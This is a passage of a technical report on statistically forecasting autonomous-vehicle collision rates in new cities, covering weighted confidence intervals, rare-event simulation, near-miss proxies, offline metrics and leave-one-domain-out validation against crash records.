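$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat R)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_k w_k^2\,c_k=\frac{185.6}{10{,}000^2},$$

and the standard error is the square root, 0.00136. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.00545 gives a rough 95 percent interval of 0.0028 to 0.0081. Epidemiologists use the same calculation when they adjust disease rates for age and sex, as in *Standardisation of rates using logistic regression*.

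The unweighted source rate of 0.0020 has an interval of 0.0011 to 0.0029, a third as wide as the forecast's. The forecast's interval is wider mostly because the forecast itself is higher. Its margin of error is 49 percent of the estimate, compared with 44 percent for the source rate. Left turns make up 5 percent of the source scenarios but account for 86 percent of the forecast's variance.

A symmetric interval is only approximate with so few collisions. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, studied the same problem for age-adjusted death rates in small populations. The most cautious of the four methods, by Fay and Feuer, replaces the normal distribution with a gamma distribution and, for the upper limit, adds one imaginary death in the most heavily weighted group. In the driving example, it gives an interval of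 0.0031 to 0.0089.

The other three methods usually give narrower intervals. But Talih and colleagues found that these methods' 95 percent intervals sometimes contained the true rate less than 95 percent of the time when a county's data were sparse and its age mix was very different from the reference population's. An operator forecasting for a very different city is in a similar position, so the cautious method is the better choice. At the time, the US National Center for Health Statistics suppressed or flagged any rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, and the example's 20 collisions only just meet that standard.

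### Errors outside the interval

All these intervals treat the weights as known and describe only how much the forecast would vary if the operator repeated the source tests. Estimating the weights by counting 200 target recordings introduces random error, which would widen the interval only slightly, but a systematic mistake, such as leaving traffic speed out of the scenario description, would move the whole interval.

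A change in outcomes also moves the true rate but not the interval. If the left-turn collision rate rises to 3 percent, as in the earlier example, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate of 0.00745 only about two-thirds of the time. With a hundred times more source data, the interval would shrink to about 0.0052 to 0.0057 and would almost never contain the true rate.

An operator can widen the interval by dividing its lower end and multiplying its upper end by $\Gamma$, the largest factor by which collision rates are assumed to differ between the domains. With $\Gamma=1.5$, the interval becomes 0.0019 to 0.0122. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are independent. If several of the ten left-turn collisions happened at one badly designed junction, they provide less information than ten independent collisions would.

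### No observed collisions

If a record contains no collisions, the estimated standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the forecast of zero is certain. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If the collision rate is $R$, the probability of no collisions in $n$ equally weighted scenarios is about $e^{-nR}$, which falls to 5 percent when $nR=3$. The rate is therefore at most $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence, or 0.0003 for 10,000 scenarios.

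With weights, the limit becomes

$$R_Q\;\le\;\frac{3\,w_{\max}}{n}.$$

If no collisions are observed in the source, the expected number there is at most 3, with 95 percent confidence. Each expected source collision adds at most $w_{\max}/n$ to the target rate, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight, so the upper limit on the target rate is $3w_{\max}/n$. In the example, this limit is 0.0012, four times the unweighted one. It assumes the worst case, in which all the danger is in left turns. The Fay–Feuer upper limit reduces to the same formula when there are no collisions and the 5 percent error is all on one side.

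An operator would need 150 million crash-free miles in the target domain to show that a policy does no worse than Waymo's rate of 0.02 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. If it used source miles instead and the largest weight were 4, it would need 600 million.

### Heavy-tailed weights

A few very large weights can make the interval wrong even when every weight is correct. Suppose another scenario type makes up 1 in 100,000 source scenarios and 1 in 1,000 target scenarios, and the policy collides in half the scenarios of that type. Its weight is 100, and it adds 0.0005 to the target collision rate.

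About 95 percent of 10,000-scenario records would contain no collision of this type. In those records the forecast is too low, and the calculated standard error is still about 0.0014. In the rest, a single collision adds 0.0100, nearly tripling the forecast. The true standard error, which accounts for both cases, is 0.0026.

The effective sample size is a poor warning sign, because including the new type would lower its expected value only from about 5,840 to 5,500. Clipping the weights would limit the jump but bias the forecast downwards.

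### Products of weights over long drives

Importance weights become extreme much faster when each is a product over time steps, as in off-policy evaluation. An operator would also need such products to correct every step of a drive for differences in how other people drive in the two domains.

Suppose each step's factor is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The product still averages 1, but its average square grows by 1 percent per step. At ten steps per second, the effective sample size is 41 percent of the actual one for a nine-second scenario and 0.26 percent for a one-minute drive. The median weight after a minute is about 0.05, so the average of 1 depends on a few drives with very large weights.

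*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) calls this growth in variance the curse of horizon. The operator may not notice it. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the true variance rises from 2.8 at 4 steps to 73,000 at 32 and 5.8 billion at 64. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the episodes with the largest weights were too rare to appear.

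Weighting individual time steps, as Katdare and colleagues do, usually reduces the variance for long drives. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) showed that it does not always do so when drives have a finite length. Scenario weights for an unchanged policy do not have this problem.

### Rare-event simulation

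Testers use importance sampling in simulation because collisions in normal traffic are rare. Without it, estimating a rate $R$ to within a relative error $\epsilon$ takes about $1/(R\,\epsilon^2)$ simulations, which is 10 million for a 10 percent error on a 1-in-100,000 event.

The ideal sampling distribution contains only the scenarios that end in a collision, in their normal proportions:

$$r^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{collision in }x\}}{R}.$$

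Here $p$ is the density of normal traffic, and we assume that $x$ fully determines the outcome. Every weight $p(x)/r^*(x)$ then equals $R$, so one simulation would give $R$ exactly. The tester can't use $r^*$, because writing it down requires knowing $R$ and which scenarios end in a collision.

The cross-entropy method approximates the ideal in rounds:

1. Simulate scenarios from an adjustable distribution, which starts as normal traffic.
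2. Select the most dangerous ones, for example the worst 1 percent.
3. Weight these by their density under normal traffic divided by their density under the current distribution.
4. Adjust the distribution to fit the weighted selection, and repeat until the selected scenarios are as dangerous as the event of interest.

O'Kelly and colleagues used this method in 2018 for the highway simulations described earlier. It needed 2 to 20 times fewer simulations. They estimated that the whole system was 10 to 300 times as fast per processor as real-world testing, mainly because the simulator ran faster than real time.

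The saving in simulations was largest for the rarest events. At the strictest of four published thresholds, 100,000 simulations gave an estimate of 20 events per million with a standard error of 9, compared with 14 for direct simulation. At the loosest threshold, direct simulation was slightly more precise. The comparison leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations used to find the sampling distribution. The estimated event was a very short time to collision, measured from the vehicle's centre, rather than an actual collision.

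Weights are hard to compute reliably when a scenario has hundreds of variables, so Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha used multilevel splitting in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019). This method repeatedly discards the safest simulations and replaces them with altered copies of the more dangerous ones. It estimates the chance of reaching each level of danger from the one before, then multiplies these chances. For an event with probability $p$, the relative variance grows like $\log(1/p)$, instead of $1/p$ as in direct sampling. Norden and colleagues estimated that OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, failed once in 1,250 simulated miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that direct sampling would have needed.

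Knowledge of the scenario can matter more than the choice of sampling method. In *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025) ran all 88,440 simulations in a study of rear-end crashes, so they knew the true answer. Ruling out parts of the search with logical constraints on the outcomes cut the error of a machine-learning sampler by up to 90 percent. With these constraints, or with separate sampling for each original crash, ordinary importance sampling did as well as the machine-learning version.

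*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two learned samplers to a commercial self-driving truck system in simulated highway cut-ins. The samplers found failures where direct simulation had found none. Finding a failure helps fix the software, but estimating a collision rate also requires knowing how often the conditions that caused the failure occur.

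### A crash-rate test calibrated to crash records

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, published in October 2026, proposes that independent testers estimate a policy's crash rate over whole trips in simulated traffic. Simulated drivers follow recorded behaviour, except that at each time step a driver may stop noticing one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. These lapses cause crashes at junctions, on roundabouts and during lane changes.

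The testers calibrate these lapses to crash statistics, as described earlier. If $A_{k,i}$ is the contribution of lapse $i$ to crashes of type $k$, and $I_i$ is the factor by which its frequency changes, the predicted frequency of that crash type is

$$\hat R_k=\sum_i A_{k,i}\,I_i.$$

They choose factors between 0.5 and 2 that minimise the total absolute difference between predicted and recorded frequencies. They then rerun the simulation and repeat the adjustment, because crashes are proportional to lapses only for small changes.

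To save simulation time, the test changes the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. This is the vehicle whose possible manoeuvres have the highest combined chance of occurring and causing a crash. The weight for a trip is still a product over time steps, but most factors are 1, which limits the growth in variance.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles in a simulated copy of Mcity, a test site in Michigan. The rate in Michigan's records is 3.00. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the testers had tuned the simulated drivers' lapses to crash statistics. There is also no particular reason to expect a small site with six signalised junctions and three roundabouts to have the same crash rate as a whole state.

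The open-source driving system Autoware.Universe crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, based on about 3,500 laps. That is about a thousand times the human rate. An earlier estimate, in *TeraSim* (2025), was 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, compared with a human rate of 1.86 per million miles. The main text of Part II gives no confidence interval for the newer estimate, so it's hard to tell whether the difference is due to chance or to changes in the software or simulated traffic.

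Both estimates also leave out perception errors, because the testers gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles. A low crash rate in such a test would not show that the policy can recognise pedestrians in another city. Part II acknowledges this omission and says that simulating realistic human driving over long periods is still difficult.

### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than collisions, so an operator can measure their rate with less driving. Suppose the 500 source left turns included 100 close encounters, ten of which ended in a collision, and 200 left turns in the target produced 40 close encounters. The operator could estimate the target's left-turn collision rate by multiplying its 20 percent encounter rate by the source's one-in-ten chance that an encounter ends in a collision. The resulting estimate of 2 percent would have a relative standard error of about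 33 percent, compared with 50 percent from counting the four collisions expected in those 200 turns. Most of the remaining error comes from the small number of source collisions, and recording more close encounters in the target would not reduce that part.

The calculation requires that close encounters are equally likely to end in a collision in both domains. If $s$ describes how close the encounter was, the condition is

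$$P_Q(Y=1\mid x,s)=P_P(Y=1\mid x,s).$$

Forecasting collisions from near misses assumes that a close encounter is as likely to end in a collision in the target domain as it was where the policy was tested. The policy can still have more close encounters in the target, whereas conditional invariance would rule out such an increase if it changed the collision rate. Counting near misses in the target can therefore reveal some changes in outcomes. But if faster traffic makes each close encounter more dangerous without making close encounters more common, the forecast will be too low.

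The definition of a near miss is also uncertain. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) says that researchers agree only that very short times to collision are dangerous, and that many encounters with times below 1.5 seconds end safely.

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate crashes without choosing a fixed conversion rate. As *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains, researchers fit a distribution to the closest encounters and extend it to the point of collision. In one common version, the share of encounters below a threshold $u$ that reach a time to collision of zero is

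$$\left(1+\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape of the tail.

The result depends heavily on $\xi$. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.3, the share is 0.1 percent if $\xi=-0.1$, 0.7 percent as $\xi$ approaches 0, and 1.7 percent if $\xi=0.1$. An estimate of $\xi$ from 100 near misses has a standard error of about 0.1, so the forecast could easily be wrong severalfold. *Simulating the Unseen* also objects that the assumptions about the tail are strong and hard to check.

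Hard braking is easier to record, and evidence links it to crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) found that road segments in California and Virginia with more hard braking also had more police-reported crashes, after adjusting for road class, ramps and changes in the number of lanes. Hard-braking data could therefore help an operator identify dangerous roads in a new city. But the data describe traffic in general, and an automated policy may brake hard more or less often than human drivers at the same level of danger.

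### Offline prediction error

A policy's offline, or open-loop, prediction error is another possible substitute, since measuring it requires only recordings of the new city. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, October 2025) tested how well such errors predict closed-loop driving by comparing 82 versions of a driving policy in the CARLA simulator. The versions differed in network design, sensors, training time and how much of the network was randomly switched off during the test.

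Their proposed measure gives more weight to errors made when the policy is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by running the network several times on the same input, each time with different parts switched off, and calculating how much its outputs vary. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations.

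| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Error after sorting actions into three coarse classes | 0.22 |
| Share of errors that are large relative to the human's action | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | 0.69 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error, using several networks to measure uncertainty | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.69 means that the measure accounts for about half of the variation in driving scores. Aich and colleagues optimised how the measure combines different errors. If they did this on the same 82 versions, the correlation would probably be lower for new policies. In tests with small remote-controlled vehicles, the measure did well on short, staged scenarios, but on longer routes ordinary action error was more closely correlated with the driving score than the measure was.

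Offline measures that check for collisions along the planned path are not necessarily better at predicting closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from NAVSIM, which scores short planned paths on recorded data, with closed-loop results from Bench2Drive. Across eight policies, NAVSIM's combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score, but its collision component had a correlation of only 0.45. Displacement error, measured on seven policies, had a correlation of −0.36, which was not significantly different from zero.

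The low figure for the collision component is weak evidence about collision rates. All eight policies scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that component, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. The driving score also penalises slow driving and unfinished routes, so a cautious policy could have the fewest collisions and still get a mediocre score.

Offline and closed-loop results can also disagree because the two tests put the policy in different situations. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an offline test evaluates the policy in situations that the recorded driver got into, while a closed-loop test uses situations that result from the policy's own actions. If a policy gradually drifts towards the edge of its lane, a recording of a well-centred human driver may contain none of the positions from which the policy would crash.

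These studies compare different policies within the same simulator or pair of benchmarks. Forecasting for a new city instead requires comparing the same policy's error with its collision rate across several domains. Even a perfect ranking of policies would not show whether doubling the offline error doubles the collision rate or leaves it unchanged. To use offline error as a substitute, an operator would need evidence from other domains that scenarios with the same description and offline error have the same collision probability, and enough collisions to estimate that probability.

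## Testing the predictions on domains with known results

Before relying on a forecast for a new city, an operator can test the same method on a city where it already knows the collision rate. The operator withholds that city's collision outcomes from the method, forecasts the rate, and compares the forecast with the recorded rate.

### Hiding one domain at a time

If the policy has driven in several domains, the operator can repeat this for each of them. This is called leave-one-domain-out testing:

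1. Choose one domain as the target and hide its outcomes. Keep its scenario descriptions if the method uses them.
2. Fit the weights, the outcome model and any correction on the remaining data, and fix every setting, such as the clipping threshold.
3. Write down the forecast and its interval.
4. Reveal the hidden outcomes and compare.
5. Repeat with the next domain as the target.

The operator has to fix the settings before seeing the true collision rate, because they can change the forecast greatly. In the three-type example, clipping the weights at 1, 2, 3 or 4 gave forecasts between 0.00185 and 0.00545. Someone who knew the true rate could choose the threshold whose forecast was closest to it.

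The operator should also hide the whole domain, because hiding a random tenth of the scenarios from every city would leave the same streets on both sides of the split. Poh, Rösch and Stiller measured how much familiar streets help the policy itself in *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026). In the NAVSIM benchmark, 89.6 percent of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data, two planners lost about 11 points out of 100 on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other cities. A planner without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost only 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

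This is a problem for reweighting. If the policy trained on the streets in its source record, its collision rates there will underestimate those in similar scenarios on new streets, so conditional invariance fails. A test can reveal this only if the policy never trained in the hidden domain. Retraining without each city in turn would produce several different policies, so it is better to keep one policy and hide only domains that are new to it. The effect may not be universal. Poh and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Löwens and colleagues that also left out Pittsburgh but found no loss in performance for another planner on a benchmark with partly re-rendered scenes.

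### Error, coverage and rank agreement

Let $\hat R_j$ be the forecast for hidden domain $j$, $\tilde R_j$ the rate in its record, and $J$ the number of domains hidden in turn. The mean absolute error is

$$\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big|\hat R_j-\tilde R_j\big|.$$

The recorded rate has sampling error too. If $R_j$ is the true rate and the forecast is independent of the hidden record, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R_j-\tilde R_j)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R_j-R_j)^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}(\tilde R_j).$$

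In the three-type example, the forecast collision rate has a standard error of 0.0014, and the rate measured from withheld results on 1,000 target scenarios would have a standard error of 0.0023. Even if every assumption held, the two rates would typically differ by about 0.0027, which is half the collision rate.

Interval coverage is the share of hidden domains whose recorded rate falls inside the forecast's interval, which must also allow for sampling error in the recorded rate. Coverage of 95 percent intervals should be about 95 percent, but a few domains aren't enough to establish this. Intervals with only 80 percent coverage would still contain all four recorded rates in 41 percent of tests on four independent domains. The operator should also report the intervals' width, because a wide enough interval will contain any recorded rate.

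Rank agreement measures whether the forecasts put the domains in the right order. If $d_j$ is the difference between domain $j$'s forecast rank and its recorded rank, and there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho_s=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{J(J^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse.

Ranking domains is usually easier than predicting their rates, because an error that affects every domain alike leaves the order unchanged. If the policy collides twice as often as forecast in every city, the rank correlation is still 1, but the operator will have twice the collisions it planned for. A correct ranking can therefore help the operator decide where to launch first, but it can't show whether any city is safe enough. Ranking is harder only when the true rates are close together, since a small error can then swap two domains.

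### Two baselines

Any method should be more accurate than two simple forecasts: the unadjusted collision rate from the source domain and the average collision rate over the known domains.

The collision rate in the source domain can be far from the rate in a new domain. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that SparseDrive, a planner trained only on Boston recordings, had a collision rate of 0.01 percent in Boston and between 0.10 and 0.51 percent in three districts of Singapore. The table treats each Singapore district in turn as untested, and the average covers Boston and the other two districts. All figures are percentages.

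| Hidden district | Observed rate | Error of the Boston rate | Forecast from the average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| One-North | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Queenstown | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The average has a smaller error than the Boston rate in two districts and a larger error in the third, so a new method has to be compared with both. The average also ranks the districts in the reverse of their true order. This always happens when all domains are weighted equally, because leaving out a dangerous domain lowers the average of the rest. The average is therefore a useful baseline for error but not for rank agreement.

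These are open-loop rates, and the Boston one is so low that it probably comes from very few colliding plans. It may also make the policy look safer than it is. The recordings come from nuScenes, and Poh and colleagues cite a finding that its standard training and test sets overlap geographically by about 85 percent.

The known results must come from the policy whose collision rate the operator wants to predict, because changing a policy can change its rate in the same domain. *RoCA* (2025) describes a module that can be added to existing planners. With the module, the Boston-trained planner VAD-T had a collision rate of 0.211 percent in Singapore, less than half its rate without the module. Neither version had adapted to Singapore.

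### An early test on pedestrian crowds

*An Information-Theoretic Approach for Estimating Scenario Generalization in Crowd Motion Prediction* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compares predicted and true collisions across several target domains. It uses simulated pedestrians rather than cars. A learned policy steers each pedestrian towards a destination, and the outcome is the number of collisions with other pedestrians.

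They used four target domains:

- designed layouts, such as a narrow doorway or a hallway with people walking both ways;
- random layouts, with obstacles, starting points and destinations placed at random;
- a crowded train station, based on recordings of real pedestrians;
- part of the Stanford campus, based on drone videos.

The researchers trained each policy on either the designed or the random layouts, called its "source" domain, and tested it on all four domains.

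The method doesn't weight source outcomes, or use them at all. It adds a score for the difficulty of the target to a score for the diversity of the source:

$$\text{predicted collisions}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{IS}(t_i)\;-\;\lambda\,H(\text{source}).$$

The interaction score $\mathrm{IS}(t_i)$ measures how much pedestrians in target scenario $t_i$ affect one another's paths. To compute it, Qiao and colleagues simulate the scenario 300 times with a simple hand-written model, varying how strongly pedestrians avoid each other. They group the paths by how large a detour each one is from the path the pedestrian would take alone. The score is the mutual information between one pedestrian's group and everyone else's, which is how much knowing the others' groups reduces the uncertainty about that pedestrian's group. The entropy $H$ is larger when the source has more varied layouts, starting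 points and destinations. Qiao and colleagues subtract it because they assume that more varied training leads to fewer collisions.

The table gives results for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Collisions are averages over pedestrians and scenarios.

| Target domain | Collisions, trained on designed layouts | Predicted | Collisions, trained on random layouts | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
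| Random layouts | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Campus | 1.36 | 1.79 | 0.71 | 1.36 |
| Designed layouts | 5.08 | 4.09 | 3.39 | 3.66 |
| Train station | 19.23 | 6.59 | 15.34 | 6.16 |

The predicted order is correct in both cases, but the prediction for the station is too low by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. For the policy trained on designed layouts, the mean absolute error over the other three domains is 4.4 collisions. Using the policy's collision count on the designed layouts as the forecast instead gives an error of 7.4, and using the average of the known domains gives 10.5.

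The score therefore beats both baselines, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Qiao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 to bring the scores close to the range of the true errors. With $\lambda=1$, three of the four predictions for that policy would be negative. The targets would still rank in the same order, because the source term is identical for all of them.

When Qiao and colleagues grouped the paths with a different algorithm, the interaction scores fell by factors of 4 to about 50, but the ranking of the four domains again stayed the same. They acknowledge that the score has no physical unit and is meant for choosing between domains.

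Ordering four domains correctly is limited evidence, because a random ordering would be correct one time in 24. The order of the campus and the random layouts depended on the policy, so Qiao and colleagues accepted either order, which raises the chance to one in 12.

The method failed for some of the policies trained to imitate demonstrations. It predicts that training on the random layouts is better for every target, but two of these policies had more collisions in the station after that training. After the same training, one of the two had its fewest collisions on the designed layouts, which the score ranks as the second-hardest target. Qiao and colleagues treat these results as outliers and suggest that the imitation policies were poor. But they present the score as independent of the model, so poor policies are a fair test of it.

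The results are also evidence against adding the two scores. Training on random instead of designed layouts reduced the reinforcement-learning policy's collisions by 0.27 on the random layouts and by 3.89 in the station. An additive formula predicts the same reduction in every domain, here 0.43. The true reductions varied less as percentages, from 20 to 48 percent, so multiplying a source factor by a target factor would probably fit better.

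### Later tests on driving policies

No published study appears to have forecast a driving policy's collision rate in several hidden domains and compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Lu and colleagues forecast discomfort for later days and weeks but not for another region, and *X4Val* reports variance reductions rather than forecast errors.

In the closest later test, Yang and colleagues registered seven predictions from Boston recordings before computing any results for Singapore. Four held, including the prediction that the policy with the most collisions in Boston would also have the most in Singapore. Another that held was that the policies would keep roughly the same order when ranked by how steady their plans stayed after a pedestrian who required no reaction was removed from the image. The rank correlation was 0.60, exactly the registered minimum, and five policies in random order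 would reach that about one time in six. One of the three failed predictions, described earlier, was that more than 70 percent of the measurements would stay within their Boston intervals.

A separate, exploratory comparison in the same paper shows that policies can keep the same ranking in a new domain even when the measured values change. The table gives the share of scenes in which a policy's plan came within 1.5 seconds of reaching a pedestrian.

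| Policy | Boston | Singapore | Rank in Boston | Rank in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 3.2% | 13.4% | 1 | 1 |
| LTF | 5.4% | 15.9% | 2 | 2 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 18.3% | 22.0% | 3 | 5 |
| AutoVLA | 19.4% | 20.7% | 4 | 4 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 25.4% | 19.5% | 5 | 3 |
| SimLingo | 61.3% | 56.1% | 6 | 6 |

In this open-loop test, which ranked policies rather than cities, the rank correlation between Boston and Singapore was 0.77. DiffusionDrive was the best policy in both cities but had four times as many close approaches in Singapore. An operator who used its Boston figure as a forecast for Singapore would have chosen the right policy but badly underestimated the risk.

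Data for a full test in simulation already exist. *CORAL* (2026) trained a policy in one town of the CARLA simulator and ran it for 100 episodes in each of eight towns, seven of them new to it. Collision rates ranged from 1 to 25 percent, so any forecast that gives every town the same rate must be wrong by at least 12 percentage points for at least one town. A researcher could withhold the results from each new town in turn and check whether weighting by road layout predicts them more accurately. The test would reveal little about collisions in traffic, because the simulated towns contained only static obstacles.

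### Pooling crash experience across cities

With real crash records from several cities, an operator can combine each city's own rate with the average of all of them. Insurers call this credibility weighting. Jang applied it to 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. In the classical version, by Bühlmann and Straub, the estimate for city $c$ is

$$\hat\lambda_c=Z_c\,\bar\lambda_c+(1-Z_c)\,\bar\lambda,\qquad Z_c=\frac{E_c}{E_c+K}.$$

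$\bar\lambda_c$ is the city's own crash rate, $\bar\lambda$ is the overall rate and $E_c$ is the miles driven in the city. $K$ is the variance of the rate within a city, for one unit of driving, divided by the variance between cities. The credibility weight $Z_c$ approaches 1 as the city's miles accumulate. It is also higher when cities differ more, because the overall rate is then less informative about any one city.

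| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Own rate per million miles | Credibility weight | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 134 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 254 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 186 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 74 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a $K$ of about 56 million miles, so a city would need that much driving before its own record counted for half of its estimate. This figure depends on the variation within a city, which Jang estimated from separate software versions and quarters. If crashes varied only by chance, the same city totals would give a $K$ of about 0.7 million miles, and every weight would be above 0.9. The low weights must therefore come from real changes over time and between versions, or from errors in the estimated miles.

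For a new city, $E_c$ is zero and the formula returns the overall rate, which is the second baseline. To do better, Jang's full model assumes that similar cities have similar crash rates. He trained a small neural network on roads, population and human crashes in 5,239 map cells, so that cells with similar human crash rates get similar descriptions. If $S$ contains the similarities between known cities, $s$ their similarities to the new one, and $\alpha$ the known cities' effects on the logarithm of the crash rate, the expected effect for the new city is

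$$s^\top S^{-1}\alpha.$$

The model also includes software versions and six descriptors, such as rain and junction density. Four cities provide too little information to estimate the descriptors' six coefficients. The coefficients' standard deviations after fitting are 0.34 to 0.47, not far below the 0.5 that Jang assumed beforehand, so the forecasts depend heavily on his assumptions.

#### Hiding each city in turn

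The crash counts allow a direct test of the second baseline. The table shows a forecast of each city's rate, calculated by dividing the other three cities' crashes by their miles.

| Hidden city | Forecast per million miles | Observed | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 4.95 | 6.98 | 2.03 |
| Phoenix | 7.41 | 2.90 | 4.51 |
| Los Angeles | 5.12 | 7.23 | 2.11 |
| Austin | 5.28 | 10.15 | 4.87 |

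The mean absolute error is 3.4 crashes per million miles, about 60 percent of the overall rate. Some of the error for Austin probably comes from its underestimated mileage.

Jang ran the same test on his models but scored them by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the observed number of crashes. Values closer to zero are better. The total was −133.2 for a single pooled rate, −28.2 for a model that allows cities to differ but does not use similarity, and −30.2 for the model with learned similarity.

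The other models' large improvement over the single rate does not show that they predicted the rates more accurately. The single rate implied about 345 crashes in Phoenix, give or take 19, but the record has 134. The model without similarity still has no information about the hidden city's own effect, but it gives a much wider interval. Jang does not report absolute errors, so his scores can't be compared directly with the 3.4 above.

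Learned similarity did not improve the predictions, and it did worst for Austin. The network gives Austin and Phoenix a similarity of 0.91 out of 1, but they have the highest and lowest crash rates of the four cities. Either the mileage error hides a real resemblance between them, or places where humans crash equally often are not equally hard for Waymo's software.

Jang attributes the result to having too few cities. He simulated extra cities with 40 crashes each and found that about twelve would be needed before learned similarity scored better than a simpler distance between city descriptors in 80 percent of tests. The simulation assumes that crash rates follow the learned similarity, so it estimates how many cities it would take to notice the advantage if the method is right, but provides no evidence that it is.

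### Why four cities are only four tests

More driving in the same cities makes each city's rate more precise but adds no new examples of moving from one city to another. Suppose the gap between forecast and true rate varies between cities with variance $\sigma^2$, and $n$ scenarios per city measure each gap with sampling variance $v/n$. If the gaps are independent, the variance of the average gap over $J$ cities is

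$$\frac{1}{J}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{v}{n}\right).$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $\sigma^2/J$ rather than zero. With $\sigma=0.002$ and a collision rate of 0.005, four cities with 10,000 scenarios each give a standard error of 0.00106. A million scenarios in each city would reduce it only to 0.00100, whereas spreading the original 40,000 over eight cities would reduce it to 0.00079.

Wang and colleagues' driving experiments have this structure. They selected 4,000 scenarios from each city and kept 800 for testing. Their Boston policy reached its goal in 42 percent of Singapore scenarios before any adaptation. If the test scenarios are independent, the standard error of that figure is under 2 percentage points. The result covers only one pair of cities, so it does not show how the same policy would do in Pittsburgh.

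Four cities give twelve source–target pairs, but these are not independent tests. If Singapore is unusual, it affects all six pairs that include it. Dividing cities into districts doesn't solve this, because districts in the same city share traffic rules, weather and driving habits. Poh and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole drives, because scenes from the same drive are correlated. For a claim about new cities, the operator would have to resample whole cities, and four are too few to give a reliable interval.

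The worst past error is also a less reliable bound on the next one when it comes from few cities. If the next city is effectively a random draw from the same population as four earlier ones, there is a one in five chance that its forecast will underestimate the true collision rate by more than any of the earlier forecasts did. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 earlier cities, however many miles the policy had driven in each.
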